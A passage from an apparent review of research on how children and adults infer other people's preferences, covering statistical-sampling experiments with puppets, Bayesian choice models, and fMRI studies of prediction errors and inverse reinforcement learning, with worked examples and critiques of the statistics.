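In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) asked whether children can infer a preference from what a person takes and what she leaves behind. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one kind, such as red discs, out of a box. The discs made up 18%, 50% or 100% of the toys in the box, and any others were blue flowers. The children then picked the toy they thought Squirrel liked from a disc, a flower and a new yellow cylinder. Over two rounds with different toys, they picked the kind he had taken an average of 1.67 times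 in the 18% condition, 1.29 times in the 50% condition and 0.96 times in the 100% condition. The 100% result did not differ significantly from the 0.67 expected from guessing.

Squirrel takes five discs in every condition, so a child who only counted his picks would treat the conditions alike. But the conditions differ in how likely he would be to take five discs if he had no preference and picked toys at random. If the box is large enough that five picks hardly change the mix, that probability is 0.18⁵, or about 1 in 5,300, when 18% of the toys are discs, and 1 in 32 when half are.

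A second puppet values discs three units more than flowers and follows the softmax rule with β = 1, so he is about 20 times as likely to take any particular disc as any particular flower. As with the canteen visits, we multiply the odds that Squirrel likes discs by the ratio of the two puppets' probabilities of making the observed choices.

| Discs in the box | Probability of five discs if indifferent | Probability of five discs if he likes them | Odds multiply by |
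|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 0.0002 | 0.36 | 1,900 |
| 50% | 0.03 | 0.78 | 25 |
| 82% | 0.37 | 0.95 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a child starts out thinking that only one puppet in a hundred likes discs this much. If she sees a puppet take five discs from the box with 18% discs, her confidence that it likes them this much should rise to 95%. If the five come from the box with 82% discs, her confidence should stay below 3%.

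Toddlers seem sensitive to the same difference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* reports that 18- to 24-month-olds watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box where that kind made up either 18% or 82% of the toys. She played happily with them in both cases, but the toddlers inferred a preference only when that kind was scarce.

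Ma and Xu (2011), in *Young children's use of statistical sampling evidence to infer the subjectivity*, tested whether children can use sampling to infer that another person's taste differs from their own, the problem posed by the broccoli task. Two-year-olds tended to assume that the other person shared their taste, but stopped assuming this when she kept taking a different toy from a box that held plenty of the one they liked. The effect was weaker in 16-month-olds. After she picked a boring toy six times from a box of mostly exciting ones, 44% offered her a boring toy, while more than half still offered her the kind they would have wanted themselves. When the box had held only boring toys, 9% offered her a boring one.

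Children probably do not infer preferences from sampling by calculating proportions. In *Do infants and preschoolers quantify probabilities based on proportions?*, neither 12-month-olds nor three- and four-year-olds did better than chance at choosing the cup whose hidden contents came from the more favourable box. The older children succeeded 71% of the time in a simpler version that did not depend on proportions, so they at least partly understood the procedure. A toddler watching an adult pick toys may need only a rough sense that the adult keeps passing over the most common kind. That is enough to distinguish 18% from 82%. It explains the preschoolers' intermediate score in the 50% condition less well, though an average of 1.29 could also come from some children noticing a pattern and others guessing.

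Kayhan, Heil and colleagues (2019), in *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, tracked this inference after each draw. They measured children's pupils, which tend to widen when a prediction fails, while a puppet drew balls from a box with four yellow balls for every green one. If a child decides after four green balls that the puppet is choosing green on purpose, a yellow fifth ball should surprise her, even though most of the balls in the box are yellow. The pupil responses of 24-month-olds fitted a model in which children make this kind of inference about the puppet, but those of 18-month-olds did not. The researchers analysed only the first sequence of five balls, which they had not planned to do, because most children lost interest after it.

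In *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience* (2025), older children who saw all the toys drawn from a jar judged which jar the toys came from much as an ideal Bayesian learner would. They had more trouble when they heard only other people's conclusions and had to infer what those people had probably drawn.

### The child as an econometrician

In *The Child as Econometrician*, Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues (2014) tried to explain the broccoli and sampling results with one model, the *mixed multinomial logit*, which economists use to estimate consumers' preferences from their purchases. It works like Jern and colleagues' model of the candy choices, but adds up the utilities of an option's features, such as being red or salty, rather than those of the candies in a bag. Each person has their own utility for each feature, and the observer's prior over these utilities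 is a normal distribution centred on zero.

For the squirrel experiment, the model has one free parameter, the variance of the prior, and its value hardly affects the fit. The predictions were close to the children's average choices except in the 100% condition, where Squirrel's picks are uninformative under the model but the children slightly favoured the disc. Lucas and colleagues suggest that children may have thought Squirrel was free to take nothing. Adding one unseen alternative to the model improved the fit and led to a testable prediction that the preference should disappear if children know he has to take something. However, matching three averages that rise in the expected order is not a demanding test of the model.

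Hu and colleagues showed 31 preschoolers a puppet that chose toy A over toy C all five times, and toy B over toy C in 7 out of 10 choices. The children never saw him choose between A and B. Although he had picked B more often, 86% of the children said he would prefer A. The model also predicts this, because many choices can make an observer confident that a preference exists, but only consistent choices show that it is strong.

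The model also reproduces how two-year-olds use other people's tastes to choose for themselves. In a study by Fawcett and Markson, one actor liked toys that the child found interesting, and another liked duller ones. When each actor then praised a toy that the child couldn't see, children tended to want the one praised by the actor who shared their taste. They relied on her less when the hidden object was something very different, such as food. The children's choices were more extreme than the model predicted, perhaps because the model starts with no information about which toys are fun.

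In their most ambitious claim, Lucas and colleagues explain the change between 14 and 18 months by proposing that infants compare two theories, one in which everyone has the same tastes and one in which each person has their own. The second theory can fit any choices that the first can, but it allows for more patterns of choice and so gives each one a lower probability. Under Bayes' rule, the simpler theory therefore stays more probable until enough evidence against it builds up.

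For example, suppose people take the food they prefer 90% of the time, and a child starts with even odds on whether she and her mother have shared or separate tastes. Each time they choose the same food from a new pair, the odds in favour of shared tastes go up by a factor of 1.64, since people with unrelated tastes would agree only half the time. After they agree on six pairs, the odds are 19 to 1. On a seventh pair, the child takes crackers and her mother takes broccoli. The odds drop only to 7 to 1, because one of them may have chosen the food she likes less. If they make the same choices from that pair again, the odds are about even, and after a third time they are 9 to 1 in favour of separate tastes.

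In simulations with a more realistic version of this comparison, the learner moved from offering crackers to offering broccoli as it saw more choices. However, Lucas and colleagues chose the foods, features and family tastes by hand. When the learner started with even odds that tastes are shared, it was also more willing to offer broccoli at an early stage, a pattern that does not appear in Repacholi and Gopnik's data. The simulation fit those data better when the learner started out 90% confident that tastes are shared. This assumption is plausible, but it builds in part of what the theory is supposed to explain.

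If the theory is right that children change their minds because of the disagreements they see, showing them more disagreements should make this happen sooner. Doan and colleagues tested this on 40 of the infants who had failed the broccoli test. Half of them watched two experimenters like different toys, and then saw one of them like the food that the infant disliked. The other half saw people agree. Straight after training, 7 of 20 in each group gave the experimenter the food she liked, and some of these infants may have failed the first test by chance. The next day, 15 of 20 in the disagreement group did so, compared with 7 of 20 in the other group.

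To test whether the trained infants had learned only to give people the opposite of what they themselves wanted, Doan and colleagues trained another 20 infants in the same way and then tested them with an experimenter who shared their taste. Thirteen gave her the food they both liked, which makes that explanation unlikely. The effect appeared only on the second day, which nobody had predicted. Sleep might explain the delay, or the first test may have served as extra training. Doan and colleagues acknowledged that their samples were small and said that a replication was under way.

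Children who have learned that tastes differ must still work out whose taste a choice reveals. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, by Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, preschoolers took one person's selections as evidence only of her own preference, but drew a different conclusion when two people made the same selection.

### Effort and efficiency

Choices are stronger evidence of what someone values when they take effort, and infants may be sensitive to this before their first birthday. Liu, Ullman, Tenenbaum and Spelke (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, showed infants an animated character that jumped a low wall to reach one target but refused to jump a medium one. To reach a second target, it jumped the medium wall but refused a high one. The character then chose between the two targets with nothing in the way. Infants looked longer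 when it chose the first target, which suggests they expected it to prefer the one it had worked harder for. Two further experiments, which replaced the walls with steep ramps and wide gaps, found the same result. The three experiments tested 80 infants in total.

This result is harder to explain away than Woodward's. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* (2025) reviews proposals that infants in false-belief experiments follow simple behavioural rules, such as "people go to where they last saw something". Infants could pass Woodward's test with a similar rule, that people keep taking what they took before, but that rule fails here because the character reached both targets equally often. Infants could still have linked the second target with bigger movements rather than with greater value. Using walls, ramps and gaps makes it less likely that they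 relied on any single visual cue, but does not rule out a general association between a target and a lot of effort.

By five or six, children can reason in both directions between cost and reward. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues tested 96 children of this age in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action* (2015). In one experiment, one puppet liked cookies more than crackers and another liked them equally. Both took crackers from a low box and left the cookies on a high one, and the children had to say which puppet couldn't climb. They tended to choose the cookie lover. The other puppet had no reason to climb, so it might have taken the crackers even if it could.

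In *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002) argued that 14-month-olds use similar reasoning to decide what to copy. The infants watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, 69% of the infants later used their own foreheads. When she was holding a blanket around herself, only 21% did, and most just used their hands. Gergely and colleagues proposed that the infants thought the adult must have some reason to use her head when her hands were free, but no better option when they were busy.

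The study tested only 27 infants, and two later studies offer explanations that don't require infants to reason about the adult's options. Paulus and colleagues (2011) noticed that infants lean on their hands when they bend down to the lamp, so they can match the movement with their own bodies when the adult's free hands rest on the table, but not when the adult is wrapped in a blanket. Beisert and colleagues (2012) suspected that the blanket distracted infants, and found that the difference disappeared once infants had time to get used to it. Infants clearly copy selectively in this task, but this is weak evidence that they think about the adult's alternatives.

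### What the inference needs to get started

An infant who expected no link between what people want and what they do would be like an observer who assumes that β is 0, and could learn nothing about people's tastes by watching them. Infants therefore need at least a crude version of the choice rule before they can learn what people like from what they choose.

Three-month-olds are a good test of how crude goal inference can be, because they can't yet reach for things themselves. In Woodward's task, they look equally long whether someone reaches for the same object in a new place or a new object in the same place. Many researchers concluded that infants have to act on their own goals before they can recognise anyone else's. Woo and colleagues' explanation is that three-month-olds do not yet know whether people reach for objects or for places. Infants who first saw someone reach for the same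 object wherever it was expected her to keep reaching for that object, while those who first saw her reach for the same place whatever was there expected her to keep reaching for that place. They formed no such expectations from passive movements. Three-month-olds seem to assume only that a reach has a goal, and to learn from experience what the goal is.

An observer also needs to compare the person's choice with what she would expect if the person had no preference. This ability seems to appear early too. Kayhan and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment by Xu and Garcia in which eight-month-olds looked longer when somebody drew a handful of balls of one colour from a box that held mostly balls of other colours.

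Young children probably don't need to understand at first that tastes differ from person to person. Families tend to like similar foods, so a child who thinks everybody shares her preferences will predict her parents and siblings fairly well, and she will soon run into exceptions. But she would learn nothing from those exceptions if she didn't already assume that actions have goals. It is still unknown whether infants are born with that assumption or learn it in their first three months.

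## Prediction errors computed on another person's behalf

Someone who watches another person make a long series of choices can apply the prediction-error rule to him, correcting her idea of him whenever her predictions are wrong. In *Learning to Simulate Others’ Decisions*, Suzuki, Harasawa and colleagues (2012) tested whether people learn this way and looked for these prediction errors in the brain.

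The starting point was the *direct recruitment* hypothesis, which holds that people predict someone else by running their own decision process with his situation as the input. In its strongest form, it implies that an observer learns about another person just as she learns for herself, using the same brain circuits and only rewards. She wouldn't learn from his choices, just as she doesn't learn from her own choices which option is rewarded.

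### A player to predict

The experiment had two tasks. In the Control task, participants repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures. Only one picture gave points on each trial, and one of the two did so 75% of the time. Participants had to learn this probability, but each picture displayed the number of points it could give, which changed at random from trial to trial.

The picture that was rewarded less often was sometimes worth more on average. If it offered 100 points and the other offered 30, it was worth 25 points and the other was worth 22.5. A risk-averse person might still choose the picture offering 30.

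In the Other task, participants watched somebody else play this game and earned a fixed reward each time they correctly predicted his choice. After each prediction, they saw which picture he had chosen and which one had paid. They believed he was an earlier participant, but a computer model generated his choices. The model learned the probability from its own prediction errors and was risk-neutral, meaning that its choices depended only on the average payoff of each picture. The researchers scanned 39 people and analysed 36, leaving out three whose choices were outliers.

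### Two errors and one update

In the model that best described these predictions, the participant keeps an estimate p of how likely the player thinks picture A is to pay. Since exactly one picture pays, the estimate for B is 1 − p. She multiplies each probability by the points on offer:

simulated value of A = p × points offered by A

A choice rule then gives the probability q that he will choose A:

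q = f(simulated value of A − simulated value of B)

Here f is an S-shaped function such as the softmax, with an adjustment for the player's attitude to risk. Every correct prediction earns the participant the same amount, so betting on A is worth more to her the higher q is. Another choice rule determines her own bet, so she sometimes bets on the less likely choice.

She then sees his outcome and his choice, and each produces an error. The *simulated-other's reward prediction error* (sRPE) is his outcome minus the outcome she predicted on his behalf:

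sRPE = r − p

where r is 1 if A paid and 0 if it did not. The *simulated-other's action prediction error* (sAPE) is his actual choice minus the probability she gave to that choice. If he chose A, this is 1 − q. But q is a probability of choosing and p is a probability of being paid, and the same change in p can shift q a lot on one trial and hardly at all on another, depending on the points. The model therefore divides the action error by a conversion factor K before using it:

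sAPE at the value level = (1 − q) / K

Finally, the model adds the two errors together, each with its own learning rate:

p becomes p + α_R × sRPE + α_A × sAPE

Suppose A offers 30 points, B offers 50, and the participant's estimate of the probability that A will be rewarded, p, is 0.6. The simulated values are then 18 for A and 20 for B. With a β of 0.1 per point, the predicted probability that the player will choose A, q, is 0.45, so the participant bets on B. The player chooses A and is rewarded. The sRPE is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the action error is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. If K is 2 on this trial, the sAPE at the value level is 0.55 / 2 = 0.275. With learning rates of 0.2 for the sRPE and 0.1 for the sAPE, p rises by 0.08 and then by 0.03, to about 0.71. If the same points come up again, q will be 0.66 and she will bet on A.

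If he had chosen A and B had paid, the sRPE would have been −0.6 and would have lowered p by 0.12. The sAPE would still have raised it by 0.03, leaving it at about 0.51. The two errors can change p in opposite directions because they correct different things. The player revises his own estimate after seeing the same outcome, so the sRPE updates her copy of that estimate along with his. His choice came from the estimate he held before the outcome, so the sAPE corrects her copy where it already differed from his. If she knew exactly where he had started and how fast he learned, she would not need the sAPE.

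### How well the model fits

The model with both errors fitted participants' predictions better than a model with either error alone. It predicted 93% of them correctly, but this figure is less informative than the comparison between models, because the points may have made the player's choice fairly obvious on many trials. Suzuki and colleagues also found that the two errors were mostly uncorrelated, and that participants' later predictions changed with the size of the sAPE and, separately, with the sign of the sRPE. A variant in which a surprising choice biased only the participant's next prediction, without changing p, fitted worse.

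All the models that included a simulated player fitted the data much better than a model in which participants ignored the game and treated whichever picture the player chose as the "correct" answer for themselves. That strategy might have let participants pass the task without simulating anyone.

If participants had treated the other player's winnings as their own, they should have been as cautious in their predictions as in their own choices. But 23 of the 36 were risk-averse when they played for themselves, and only three were when they predicted the risk-neutral player. To test whether people are just less cautious with somebody else's points, the researchers ran a separate experiment with 22 people and added a risk-averse player. Participants' predictions became more cautious to match his choices.

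### What the observer learns

The quantity p is the player's belief about how often a picture yields a reward, not a preference. Participants could assume that he wanted points, and they could see how many were on offer. They also saw his rewards, so they did not have to infer from his choices alone which pictures had been worth choosing.

The player's attitude to risk was the one preference participants had to find out. They evidently did, since they predicted both the risk-neutral and the risk-averse player well. But the model does not explain how, because it gives each participant one fixed assumption about the player's attitude to risk. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned this attitude as they went along.

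If participants also learned about the player's preferences, the sAPE may partly reflect that learning. For example, a participant might first assume that the player is as cautious as she is. If he then takes a gamble she would have refused, she may conclude that he minds risk less than she thought. In a model that holds his attitude to risk constant, this can only appear as a change in p, so learning about his preferences would be mistaken for learning about his beliefs.

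The sRPE has a similar problem. The participant and the player see the same outcomes, so the participant's estimate of what the player expects should be close to her own estimate of how often A pays. She could be learning about the pictures for herself and considering his attitude to risk only when she predicts his choice. Her behaviour and the error signal in her brain would look much the same either way. To tell these possibilities apart, an experiment needs a player who believes or wants something that the participant does not. Garvert and colleagues (2015), who had people learn a partner's preferences, did not find an error signal defined from the partner's point of view.

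### Where the errors appear

The sRPE correlated with activity only in the vmPFC. A prediction error should rise with the reward and fall with the expected reward, and the vmPFC signal did both. This check matters because Wilson and Niv showed that a signal tracking value can easily look like one tracking prediction error. The correlation also remained when the analysis controlled for the simulated values and for the participant's own errors about whether her prediction would be right. In the Control task, the same part of the vmPFC tracked prediction errors about the participant's own rewards.

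The sAPE correlated with activity in the right dmPFC, the TPJ/pSTS on both sides, the right *dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (dlPFC), on the upper outer side of the frontal lobe, and a few other areas, including the thalamus.

If these signals drive learning, people with stronger signals should learn more from the corresponding error. Suzuki and colleagues compared each person's signal strength with the learning rate that the model estimated from that person's predictions.

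| Error | Region | Correlation with learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| sRPE | vmPFC | 0.36 |
| sAPE | dmPFC | 0.33 |
| sAPE | dlPFC | 0.29 |

All three correlations are positive but modest. With 36 people, a correlation of 0.36 is compatible with a true value from about 0.04 to 0.6. The researchers used one-sided tests because they had predicted positive correlations, and the dlPFC result would not have been significant in a two-sided test. All three correlations became stronger when the researchers removed outliers, and the dmPFC correlation rose to 0.55. A few unusual participants therefore did not create the result, but the size of the change shows how much a few people can matter in a sample this small.

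### Disrupting the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex

Even a reliable correlation doesn't show that learning depends on the area. Kang, Moisa and colleagues (2024), in *Causal involvement of dorsomedial prefrontal cortex in learning*, tested whether it does by applying rapid bursts of magnetic pulses, which temporarily make the tissue underneath less excitable. They aimed at the spot where the dmPFC had responded most strongly to the sAPE in the 2012 experiment. In a separate session, the same 30 people received the pulses at the top of the head as a control.

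Afterwards, participants watched a demonstrator choose between two pictures, one of which paid 70% of the time and the other 30%. On each trial they predicted his choice and then chose a picture for themselves. They did not see their own winnings until the end, so they had to learn from him. In some blocks they saw both his choices and his outcomes, and in others only his choices. Some demonstrators learned the task well. Others chose at random, so participants could learn only from the outcomes of those choices.

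When participants saw only the choices of a good demonstrator, stimulating the dmPFC made them pick the better picture less often and predict his choices less accurately. The stimulation had no detectable effect on learning from a random demonstrator's outcomes or, in another condition, from the participants' own outcomes.

This pattern fits the idea that the area helps people learn from others' choices and is less important for learning from their rewards. But the evidence for such a specific role is not strong, because Kang and colleagues found no significant interaction between stimulation and condition. They had planned the separate comparisons, but finding an effect in one condition and not in another doesn't show that the conditions differ.

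They also report Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are with and without an effect of stimulation. For participants' own choices after watching the good demonstrator, the data were about seven times as likely if stimulation had an effect. For learning from the random demonstrator's outcomes, they were about 50 times as likely if it had none. Both results support the proposed role. But for participants' predictions of the good demonstrator, the Bayes factor was 0.78, which slightly favours no effect, even though the conventional test was significant (p = 0.018).

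Stimulation did not significantly reduce the accuracy of participants' predictions when they saw both the choices and the outcomes of a good demonstrator, which is the condition most like the 2012 experiment. One explanation is that people can rely on outcomes when they learn less from choices. If so, the dmPFC may have contributed to learning in the 2012 experiment without being necessary for it.

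Kang and colleagues also compared several models of what the stimulation had disrupted. In the best one, participants learn how predictable the demonstrator is, and this determines how much they learn from his choices. Stimulation disrupted their learning about his predictability. The 2012 model instead keeps the learning rate for the sAPE constant. A varying rate makes sense because a surprising choice is informative only if the person usually chooses consistently. The dmPFC may therefore help set how much people learn from an action error, and the error itself may be computed elsewhere.

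The main support for this model over a simpler one, in which stimulation directly reduces learning from actions, comes from differences between people. Under stimulation, performance dropped more in participants whose predictability learning changed more, with a correlation of 0.34. The corresponding correlation in the simpler model was −0.02. However, the 0.34 is based on a one-sided test of 30 people, so it is about as uncertain as the correlations from 2012.

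### Using a prediction that may be wrong

People often need to predict what someone else will do because their own best choice depends on it. *Decision-Making with Predictions of Others’ Likely and Unlikely Choices* (Ma, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory as the 2012 experiment, examined how people use such predictions when they are unsure of them. Participants chose between two options whose payoffs depended on which option another person picked. They had to decide before learning that person's choice.

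Suppose the other person has a 55% chance of picking the option on the right. If he does, the participant can get 50 points from the left option or 60 from the right. If he picks left, she can get 60 from the left or 15 from the right. Her chance of being paid is the same for both options. If she considers only his more likely choice, she should choose right, but if she weighs both possibilities, left is worth 54.5 points and right about 40.

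The researchers scanned 62 people and analysed data from 48. They excluded eight whose choices in simpler trials did not reflect both probabilities and points, and six who moved too much. Participants relied mostly on the difference in value that would result from the other person's likely choice, but sometimes also used the difference from his unlikely choice. The value difference for the likely choice correlated with activity in the posterior cingulate cortex, towards the back of the brain's midline, and the difference for the unlikely choice correlated with activity in the right dlPFC.

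Ma and colleagues propose a sequence in which the left amygdala signals the prediction, these two areas use it to compute the value of the participant's options, and the medial prefrontal cortex combines the results. This order is less certain than the correlations because they inferred it partly from the timing of the BOLD signal, which is slow.

In this experiment, the screen displayed the probability that each option would pay, so participants did not have to learn it. The results therefore can't confirm or refute the account of the sRPE and sAPE. The right dlPFC responded in both studies, in 2012 after a player had made a surprising choice and in 2024 when participants considered what an unlikely choice would mean for them. The region may have a general role in dealing with unexpected choices, or both situations may simply demand more thought.

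### The disputed role of the striatum

In the 2012 experiment, the ventral striatum tracked errors about participants' own rewards in the Control task but did not track the sRPE, the error about the player's rewards. This is odd because the striatum has the best-established response to prediction errors of any brain region. Suzuki and colleagues suggest that it may respond to another person's outcomes only when they feel personal, for example when people compare their winnings with the other person's or see that person as similar to themselves.

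Later experiments disagree about how the brain's responses to prediction errors depend on who benefits. Jin (2022) scanned people who were learning which partners would cooperate, either for themselves or on another person's behalf. The ventral striatum responded preferentially to errors when participants were learning for themselves, while part of the anterior cingulate cortex, next to the vmPFC, responded to errors in both cases. But *Increased Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Activity in Adolescence Benefits Prosocial Reinforcement Learning* reports error signals in both the vmPFC and the ventral striatum, whether the participant, another person or nobody benefited.

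The result for nobody shows that the vmPFC can follow a prediction error without anyone else's point of view being involved. In these experiments, participants made the choices themselves and compared the outcome with their own expectations, even when someone else got the reward. To compute the sRPE in the 2012 experiment, they instead compared the outcome with what they thought the player expected. The adolescence study also tested for these errors in three preselected regions, where a weaker signal can reach significance than in a whole-brain search.

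Combining many studies should help with small samples, but only if the studies measured the same thing. In *Learning under social versus nonsocial uncertainty*, Martinez‐Saito and Gorina (2022) pooled 28 experiments on social prediction errors (976 participants) and 31 on nonsocial ones (713 participants). When they analyzed where the reported peaks of activity clustered, they found activity in the striatum for both kinds of error and no region that differed between them. When they also took into account how strong the effects were, they found activity in the striatum and medial frontal areas for both kinds, and in the insula only for social errors. In this second analysis, a small area in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex was more active for social errors than for nonsocial ones.

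Martinez‐Saito and Gorina conclude that people mostly use the same machinery to learn in social and nonsocial situations. With their second method, the strongest response to social errors was close to where the sRPE had appeared in the vmPFC. However, their social category is very broad. It includes surprise at disagreeing with a group and at a person who turns out to be less warm than expected. It also combines the sRPE and sAPE from the 2012 experiment into one set of results, so the analysis can't show whether those two errors are processed in different brain areas. The analysis also excluded areas where activity fell as the error rose, although the ventral striatum had responded this way to observed outcomes in at least one earlier experiment.

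An earlier meta-analysis, *Common and distinct neural correlates of personal and vicarious reward* (Morelli, Sacchet and Zaki, 2015), compared 25 studies of people seeing others receive rewards with 42 studies of people receiving rewards themselves. The vmPFC responded in both cases. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded more to people's own rewards.

Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, cite this analysis as confirmation that the vmPFC encodes reward prediction errors for oneself and for others, and as evidence against a role for the striatum in errors about other people's rewards. They do describe the findings on the striatum as mixed. But Morelli and colleagues compared reward with no reward, which can't separate prediction errors from value, and they deliberately left out analyses that tracked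 a quantity such as prediction error from trial to trial. Their analysis also did not include the 2012 experiment, so it does not test that experiment's result.

The names of the regions add to the confusion, because two studies that both report activity in the dmPFC may have found it in quite different places. In Morelli and colleagues' analysis, the dmPFC response to other people's rewards peaked about five centimetres in front of and below the dmPFC site from 2012. Kang and colleagues point out that researchers have also called the 2012 site the pre-supplementary motor area or part of the anterior cingulate cortex.

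Some of the disagreement may also be statistical. Most of the studies that Martinez‐Saito and Gorina pooled had about 15 to 40 participants, and the studies used different thresholds for what counts as activity. With so few people, a real signal can easily miss the threshold in one region and pass it in another. So the 2012 experiment is reasonable evidence that the vmPFC follows something like the sRPE, but much weaker evidence that the striatum does not.

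### Learning from imagined rewards

In the 2012 experiment, participants had to imagine what the player expected but saw what he actually got. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can also learn from outcomes they only imagine. Each of 49 participants completed 96 trials. On each trial, they chose between two acquaintances whom they neither liked nor disliked much, spent eight seconds imagining a scene with the person they had chosen, and rated how pleasant it was.

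The researchers supplied pleasant scenes, such as the acquaintance wishing the participant well on her birthday, and unpleasant ones, such as the acquaintance returning her bike broken. The scenes were pleasant 80% of the time for some acquaintances and only 30% of the time for others. To calculate the prediction errors, the researchers classified each rating as pleasant or unpleasant and used the result as the reward r in the basic update rule.

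Participants learned to choose the acquaintances who came with more pleasant scenes, and said afterwards that they liked those acquaintances more than before. The update rule fitted their choices better than four alternatives, including one in which people tend to repeat earlier choices. The prediction errors correlated with activity in the ventral striatum. When the errors were larger, this activity was also more closely linked to activity in the dmPFC, which carried information about which acquaintance the participant was imagining.

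An error signal therefore does not seem to require a real reward, which makes it more plausible that people could learn by imagining how someone else would react, for instance when they consider possible gifts for a friend. But the participants rated their own pleasure and never had to work out what the acquaintance would enjoy.

The errors might also have come from surprise at reading a pleasant or unpleasant sentence, rather than from imagination. Dabas and colleagues found that a response lasting the full eight seconds fitted activity in the striatum better than a brief one. This favours imagination, though people may also keep thinking about a sentence that pleased them. In a more direct test of learning on another person's behalf, participants would imagine events that a friend would enjoy but they themselves would not.

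## Learning from choices when the rewards are hidden

In Suzuki and colleagues' experiment, participants saw every reward the player got, and he wanted points just as they did. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017), the first fMRI study of inverse reinforcement learning, participants saw none of the rewards, and one of the two people they watched had tastes opposite to their own. The participants could still work out which choices were good for themselves.

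### Three machines and two strangers

Participants first ranked ten foods by choosing between pairs. They then watched two men, called Franky and Andrew, choose between pairs of foods until the participants knew what each man liked. One man's tastes were close to the participant's own, and the other's were roughly the reverse. Afterwards, all the participants could correctly rank the foods from each man's point of view. Both men were computer simulations, but participants believed they were watching real people on a live video feed.

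Next, the participant watched the same man play three slot machines. The machines gave out the same three foods in different proportions, and he liked each food to a different degree. On 100 trials he chose between two of the machines and found out which food he had won, while she saw only his choice. On another 50 trials, mixed in with these, she chose a machine for herself, again without seeing which food it gave out. At the end, the researchers drew one of her choices at random and asked her to eat what that machine gave out. They tested 50 people and analysed 43, leaving out seven because of head movement or technical problems.

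Copying the man who shares her tastes works well, but copying the other man would lead her to the food she likes least. Participants mostly avoided this mistake. The rates at which they chose their own best, middle and worst machines correlated with the rates at which each man chose his, with a rank correlation of 0.7 for the similar man and 0.6 for the dissimilar man.

Collette and colleagues concluded that learning from someone different is harder, based on a one-tailed test (p = 0.04). In the published reviews, the referees worried that the researchers had used this test because a two-tailed one gave no significant result. Collette and colleagues replied that a difference in this direction was the natural prediction. That is reasonable, but a two-tailed test would have given a p of about 0.08, so the evidence for the difference is weak.

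### From his choice to the food

In an example that Collette and colleagues gave the referees, a participant loves Cheetos, quite likes Lays crisps and hates boiled pigs' feet, and Andrew has the opposite tastes. She sees him choose machine A over machine B. Since he loves pigs' feet, A probably gives out more of them than B, so she should prefer B.

An ideal Bayesian observer would consider every sequence of foods that Andrew might have won, how each sequence would have changed his beliefs, and how likely his choices would have been given those beliefs. With three foods, there are about 59,000 possible sequences after ten choices and about 5 × 10⁴⁷ after 100. Collette and colleagues formulated this model but considered it impractical to compute, so they fitted a shortcut to people's choices.

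In the shortcut, the observer might start by giving each food a probability of one third on every machine. When Andrew chooses a machine, she multiplies its three probabilities by three constants, the largest for his favourite food and the smallest for his least favourite. For the machine he rejected, she uses the same constants in reverse order. She leaves the third machine's probabilities unchanged because he could not choose it.

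Andrew and the participant each value their favourite food at 3, the middle one at 2 and the worst at 1. With constants of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and after rescaling each machine's probabilities to add up to 1, she gets the following beliefs.

| Machine | Pigs' feet | Lays | Cheetos | Value to Andrew | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (he chose it) | 40% | 33% | 27% | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| B (he rejected it) | 27% | 33% | 40% | 1.87 | 2.13 |
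| C (not on offer) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 | 2.00 |

She calculates the last column by multiplying each probability by her own value for that food and adding the results. If Franky, who shares her tastes, had made the same choice, the probabilities of Cheetos and pigs' feet would swap and she would lean towards A.

She can learn about B from Andrew's choices, even though he learns nothing about a machine he doesn't play. If he keeps rejecting a machine, it has probably disappointed him before.

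### Why the middle machine matters

A participant could also do well without thinking about the food. If she knows that Andrew's tastes are the reverse of hers, she can notice which machines he prefers and choose the others. Collette and colleagues tested three models of this kind.

In the *imitation* model, each machine starts with a value of 0.5. When Andrew chooses a machine, its value V becomes V + η(1 − V), where η is a learning rate. Before the participant chooses for herself, she converts this value into (1 − θ)V + θ(1 − V). At θ = 0 she copies him, and at θ = 1 she reverses his preferences, so a value of 0.8 becomes 0.2. *Counterfactual imitation* also lowers the value of the machine he rejected. In the third model, she works out how he ranks the machines but not which foods they give out.

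The inverse reinforcement learning model fitted people's choices better than the other three models did, and it fitted better than the basic imitation model for almost every participant. The basic imitation model is a fairly weak comparison, because its values can rise but never fall, so even an unpopular machine can end up with a high value. The counterfactual imitation model doesn't have this problem, but it also fitted worse than the inverse reinforcement learning model.

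The inverse and imitation models differ most in what they predict for the middle machine. Suppose each machine gives out one food 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time. Two participants both value Cheetos at 10 and pigs' feet at 0, but one values Lays at 9 and the other at 1.

| Participant | Mostly Cheetos | Mostly Lays | Mostly pigs' feet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values Lays at 9 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 3.8 |
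| Values Lays at 1 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

For the first participant, the middle machine is nearly as good as the best one, and for the second it is nearly as bad as the worst. But the simulated men had evenly spaced tastes, so they chose their middle machine at a rate about halfway between the other two. Someone who copies or reverses their choices will also choose the middle machine at about that rate, however much she likes Lays. Participants varied a lot in how often they chose the middle machine after watching the dissimilar man, and the inverse model captured this variation much better.

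However, the researchers did not predict each participant's choices from a measure of how much she liked the middle food. They knew only how she ranked the foods, and they estimated the model's constants partly from her choices of machine. Collette and colleagues acknowledge that these constants, meant to describe how she updates her beliefs, can also reflect differences in taste. So the better fit is good evidence that people did more than copy or reverse, but weaker evidence that they kept track of the probability of each food.

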